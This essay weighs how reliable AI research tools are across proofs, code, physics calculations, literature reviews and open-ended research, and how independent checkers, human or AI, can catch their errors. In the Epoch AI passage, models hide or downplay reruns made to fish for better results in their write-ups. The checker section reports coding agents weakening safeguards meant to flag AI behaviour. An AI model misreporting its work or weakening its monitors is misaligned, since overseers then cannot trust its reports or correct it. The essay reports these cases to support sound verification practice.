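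Each field needs several people who can do the work without the tool, keep practicing and train successors. No single number suits every field. If each specialist has a 5 percent chance of catching a fault, it takes 59 of them to have a 95 percent chance that at least one will catch it, but if each has a 50 percent chance, five are enough. A few excellent checkers may therefore be more useful than many mediocre ones, as long as they don't all rely on the same model. They also need time to check and somewhere to report what they find.

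One institution could keep a skill for everyone if the skill is easy to write down and people can wait while someone relearns it. Computing a table of logarithms is one example, because de Prony's method is still on paper and a mathematician could revive it in an afternoon. The institution could also keep old software, raw data and problems with known answers, which people need for testing new tools. If part of the skill can't be written down, the institution would have to employ practitioners as well as keep documents, and two institutions would be safer than one because they could check each other's work.

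## How AI research tools measure against the three conditions

How much skill people need to keep depends partly on the tool that replaces it, and AI research tools are much safer to rely on for some tasks than for others. In late 2026, five kinds of research work compare roughly like this:

| Task | Verification | Detectable failure | Fallback competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Lean checks every step | Faulty steps fail at once, but a wrong statement may pass | Mathematicians can check by hand, slowly |
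| Code with tests | Covers only what the tests cover | Good if people write strong, separate tests | Common |
| Well-defined calculation | High scores on benchmarks, or a second calculation | A wrong number often looks plausible | Experts have it, but beginners are losing practice problems |
| Literature review | Software can look up citations, but nobody can specify a good review | Fake sources are easy to find, misread ones harder, missing ones hardest | Common among experienced researchers |
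| Open-ended research | None | Takes an expert who examines the work closely | People still do this better than AI |

### Proofs and code

Formal proof is closest to the pocket calculator, because Lean leaves people only to confirm that the theorem is the one they meant.

Tests do a similar job for code, but they cover only the cases somebody thought of. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* describes a 2026 field report by OpenAI and academic partners on eight projects in which scientists used agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex to repair or rewrite research software. One team rebuilt STAR, a program that finds where short stretches of genetic code belong in a genome. The new version matched the old one more than 99.8 percent of the time on 10,000 yeast sequences. The old program's output was the standard, so the comparison could catch new mistakes but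 not any that STAR already made.

In a rewrite of the statistics package bayesm, an agent inverted one setting, so that a value of 4, for example, would have acted as 1/4. A separate bug in the calculation passed the tests that compared the new results with the old ones. Only people who knew to run a further check could have detected it. The researchers generated thousands of datasets from known values and checked where the true value ranked among the program's estimates. If the program were right, every rank would be about equally common, but low ranks came up too often.

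Philip Ewels, who led another of the projects, warned that agents can be "eloquent, convincing, and confidently wrong," and that people easily overlook their errors. Ewels built separate tests and never let a model judge its own accuracy.

Code can also pass its tests and still be unusable. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports in its *Research Update* (2025) that Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed automatic tests on 38 percent of a set of programming tasks. The update also lists faults that tests don't catch, such as missing documentation and code that is hard to maintain. According to The Decoder, another METR study found that project maintainers would reject about half of the solutions that pass a widely used coding benchmark.

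Success also depends on the kind of task. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates how often agents finish tasks for the company's researchers without human help. Between August 1 and October 18, agents did so an estimated 79 percent of the time when monitoring training runs for problems, but 25 percent of the time when writing the code that runs finished models (EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives both figures). These estimates cover the mix of models that staff were using, not a single version.

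A success rate of 25 percent isn't necessarily dangerous, since a researcher who steps in has usually noticed that something is wrong. But the estimates don't show how many of the apparent successes contained a mistake that nobody noticed.

### Well-defined calculations

The best evidence for the calculator objection comes from theoretical physics. For *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), published in October, physicists contributed 50 research problems with answers that nobody had published. Most were variations on recent papers, and a world expert could typically solve one in a day or less. In one, the task was to redo a five-dimensional black-hole calculation in four dimensions, which took an author of the original paper about a day. Five AI agents tried all 50 problems once each, with access to the web and to software tools:

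| Model | Correct answers out of 50 |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 |

Astra cost less than $3 a problem on average. Its score was lower at first because several more of its answers differed from the experts' solutions. When the experts rechecked their solutions, they found subtle errors, and their corrected answers matched Astra's.

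Astra's result is very good, and the reservations about it are small. A single run of 50 problems can't establish a very low error rate. If Astra got 9 percent of such problems wrong, it would have about a 5 percent chance of making at most one mistake in 50, so its real error rate could be several times the 2 percent it showed. The physicists also had less reason to recheck problems where Astra agreed with them, and would have missed any error they shared with it.

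Detection is the weaker point, because the answers were numbers and a wrong number rarely looks wrong. An expert who read the working would easily have spotted some of the weaker models' mistakes, such as when Gemini and GLM used the five-dimensional formulas for the four-dimensional problem. Opus made subtler mistakes. In one problem, it took its starting data from a related paper instead of using the data the question specified.

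Physicists still have the fallback competence, and they used it to settle the disagreements with Astra. Chandra and colleagues point out that some of these problems would until recently have made good first projects for young researchers. Supervisors can now assign them only as exercises, because an agent can get the result for a few dollars. Students could still learn from the exercises, but they lose the reward of finding something new.

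Doing physics also takes more than calculation. A physicist first needs a theory, a question worth asking about it and a way to turn that question into a calculation. In Chandra and colleagues' experience, agents are still poor at choosing interesting problems and at switching to a simpler one when the original is too hard. They acknowledge they can't quantify this and that other researchers may have found otherwise.

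### Literature reviews

A citation can be wrong because the source doesn't exist or because it doesn't support the claim. *MuninAI* (2026) credits Li and colleagues with a framework for checking these two problems separately. A review can also leave out a source it needed.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, looked for nonexistent sources by searching scholarly databases for the titles of 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. Some real references never match because they are misspelled or obscure, so the researchers measured how often this happened before language models came into use and counted only the unmatched references above that rate. Projecting from data up to August 2025, they estimated that 146,932 made-up references appeared that year in the four collections they studied. Nobody can tell which models produced these references.

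The rates were low, between 0.2 and 0.4 percent of references in three of the collections and 1.9 percent in the fourth. But the made-up references were spread thinly over many papers, and Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8 percent of those in papers submitted to arXiv, a server for papers that haven't been peer reviewed, passed its moderators. They also followed 2,241 biology papers from a similar server into journals, where 85.3 percent of the made-up references remained.

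AI researchers have the same problem. Emami, Willard and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite a review that found 100 made-up citations in 51 papers accepted in 2025 by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. In 2026 another conference, ACL, flagged more than 100 accepted papers. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) reports that a Lancet study found 4,046 made-up citations in 2,810 biomedical papers.

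Looking up a title takes no special expertise, and the automatic search by Zhao and colleagues matched 95 percent of references before any further work. These errors were very easy to detect, but authors, moderators and reviewers mostly didn't look for them. Journals could remove most of the problem by running such a search on every submission.

Newer models don't necessarily invent fewer sources. *ResearchMath-14K* (May 2026) compared older and newer models on mathematics questions without internet access. The share of made-up references rose from 10.2 percent with DeepSeek R1 to 20.1 percent with DeepSeek V4-Pro, but fell from 22.2 to 14.7 percent between an older and a newer large Qwen model. In every pair, the newer model cited more, and its answers contained more made-up references on average. The paper suggests that newer models may have learned during training to search and cite routinely,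 and that they keep citing even without a search tool. If so, giving them one should reduce the number of made-up references.

A database search can't show whether a real source supports the claim. In *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (July 2026), a model small enough to run on a personal device wrote research summaries with citations. When another model checked them, the cited papers supported about 58 percent of the claims at best. In one such case, the small model had also found only about 40 percent of the papers that human authors had cited on the same subject. The leading models are far larger and should do better.

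Finding a missing source takes someone who knows the field. On papers with made-up references, the last-listed author had published between 27 and 73 percent fewer earlier papers than the last-listed author on comparable papers, depending on the collection. This may be because inexperienced researchers find it harder to recognize a fake, but they may also use AI more or be in more of a hurry.

### Open-ended research

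Nobody can write the tests for open-ended research in advance. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS. The agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, extra computing for experiments and full web access. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed its work as they would a conference submission.

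The agent did all the engineering without human help, but the reviewers rejected both of its papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. It had proposed much the same directions as the original researchers, then abandoned them after testing them on small or artificial datasets. It presented the weak negative results as findings and left more than half of its model budget unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the experiment on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol, that model failed in nearly all the same ways.

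Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the work and might have preferred their own approach. Two of the researchers acknowledge in a summary, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, that they were already known for a position in the debate over AI's future. But ordinary peer review isn't a reliable alternative. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same submissions, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

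The research group Epoch AI asked models to invent a method for further training AI models that matched one from a recent paper they had never seen. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of processor time. Sol's method achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, or 35 percent on a generous reading that ignores how much it slowed training. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

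Both models' write-ups made the results look better than they were. The models had repeated nearly identical training runs, which makes a good score more likely by chance. The best of ten identical runs will beat the average run by about 1.5 standard deviations even if the method does nothing. Fable 5 wrote in its working notes that its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints," but it mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left its reruns out. Epoch's researchers could find this because they had the full record of what the models did. Someone with only the write-ups would have had little reason to suspect it.

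GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 had probably seen the paper on the human method during training, but they still failed to match its results.

Agents do better when an expert works with them. Emami and colleagues describe a computer scientist who used Gemini 3 Pro to write up a theorem they had never had time to publish. Over eight exchanges, the model drafted the paper and expanded the proofs, while the expert pointed out missing earlier work and corrected a false assumption. Without that correction, the paper could have been misleading.

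### Rapid progress and uneven reliability

An optimist can reply that such evidence quickly goes out of date. In February 2025, *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)* (2025) found that the best models, including OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini, left most research-level problems unsolved. Twenty months later, Astra solved 49 of 50 problems in a different collection. Inside OpenAI, the share of two-to-four-hour tasks that agents finished without help rose from 23 percent in March 2026 to 46 percent in October, and the share for four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13 to 35 percent. OpenAI cautions that its researchers may also have changed which tasks they hand over. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded from tests of public models in November that, in the words of their title, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They added that these capabilities are getting harder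 to measure.

The optimist can also point out that scientists and models can now check each other's work. Physicists found errors in their own solutions because Astra's answers differed from theirs. If models become clearly more accurate than people at such work, a scientist who insists on calculating alone will put more errors into the literature than one who uses them.

A skeptic could still object that users can't tell from a good average where the errors are. In one set of results from *PHYRD* (2026), an October benchmark based on physics papers, GPT-5.6 Sol got full marks on 22 of 29 tasks but only 2 out of 6 and 2 out of 5 on two others. Without web access, Astra wrongly rejected two of Chandra and colleagues' problems as impossible. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried both models and four others on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none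 met its standard for an employee.

Agents also don't reliably signal when they reach their limits. Emami and colleagues gave an agent based on GPT-5-mini ten research tasks and encouraged it to ask the user for help. It asked one question across all ten and otherwise made assumptions, even when it lacked something important. When they told it to ask before every step, it asked 92 questions and its score fell. GPT-5-mini is a small, older model, so newer ones may be better at judging when to ask.

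In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that benchmarks make AI look more capable than it is in practice. He compared estimates of how long a task models can finish 80 percent of the time, and in November he calculated that the estimates based on benchmarks were 33 times as long as those based on OpenAI's internal data. He thinks this is partly because benchmarks favor tasks a machine can grade. However, the two figures don't measure quite the same thing, since a researcher may step in because they have changed their mind about what they want.

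Both sides are probably right about different tasks. Mol (2026) observes in *How to be a scientist in the age of AI* that models are strongest where answers can be verified, because developers can train them by automatically rewarding right answers. This supports the calculator objection, since AI tends to be most reliable where people can most easily check it. But it also suggests that a model that calculates very well may not be as good at judging which of two conflicting studies to believe.

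### Whether a second AI can be the checker

People who have too little time or skill to check an AI's work could ask another model to do it. AI reviewers can find real problems. In Kirgis and colleagues' experiment, AI reviews of the agent's drafts raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, and the agent's self-reviews never recommended acceptance. But the agent mostly responded by adding caveats, and nobody who could have changed the research design acted on the errors.

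A checker also has to make different mistakes from the model it checks. Suppose a physicist had Astra and Opus both solve Chandra and colleagues' 50 problems, then looked into every disagreement. No other model solved the one problem Astra missed, so Opus's 46 correct answers were all among Astra's 49. The physicist would have had only three false alarms. The models would also have disagreed on the problem they both missed, unless they gave the same wrong answer. With DeepSeek as the checker, there would have been 22 false alarms, enough to make most people stop looking into the disagreements.

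Gemini, GLM and DeepSeek were developed by three different companies, but without web access they all calculated lengths in the black-hole problem when it called for areas. A weaker model can still sometimes catch what a stronger one misses. DeepSeek v4 Pro did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol overall but outscored it on four of the 29 PHYRD tasks.

A checking model that read only the write-ups in Epoch AI's study would have had the same misleading account as a human reader. A checker would need the original question, the data and the record of every run, and preferably would work out its own answer before seeing the first model's argument.

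The first model must also be unable to change the checker. EconoTimes reports that, according to an OpenAI incident report of October 20, two of the company's internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behavior. A checker is harder to undermine if it runs on a separate system and the first model can't edit its tests.

People can estimate how many errors two checkers have missed by comparing what they found. Suppose one finds 12 errors in a manuscript, the other finds 10, and 8 of these errors are on both lists. The second checker found 8 of the first one's 12, or two-thirds. If its 10 errors are also two-thirds of all the errors, there are about 15 in total. Together the checkers found 14, so about one is left. But this estimate will be too low if both checkers overlook the same kind of error.

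The most independent checks often don't use an AI model. Lean, a search for a cited title and the test with made-up datasets don't share a language model's blind spots. Chandra and colleagues had the agents calculate numbers and compared those, because using a language model to judge whether two formulas were equivalent would have added another source of error. But a comparison could show only that Astra and an expert disagreed, and people who understood the physics had to work out which of them was right.
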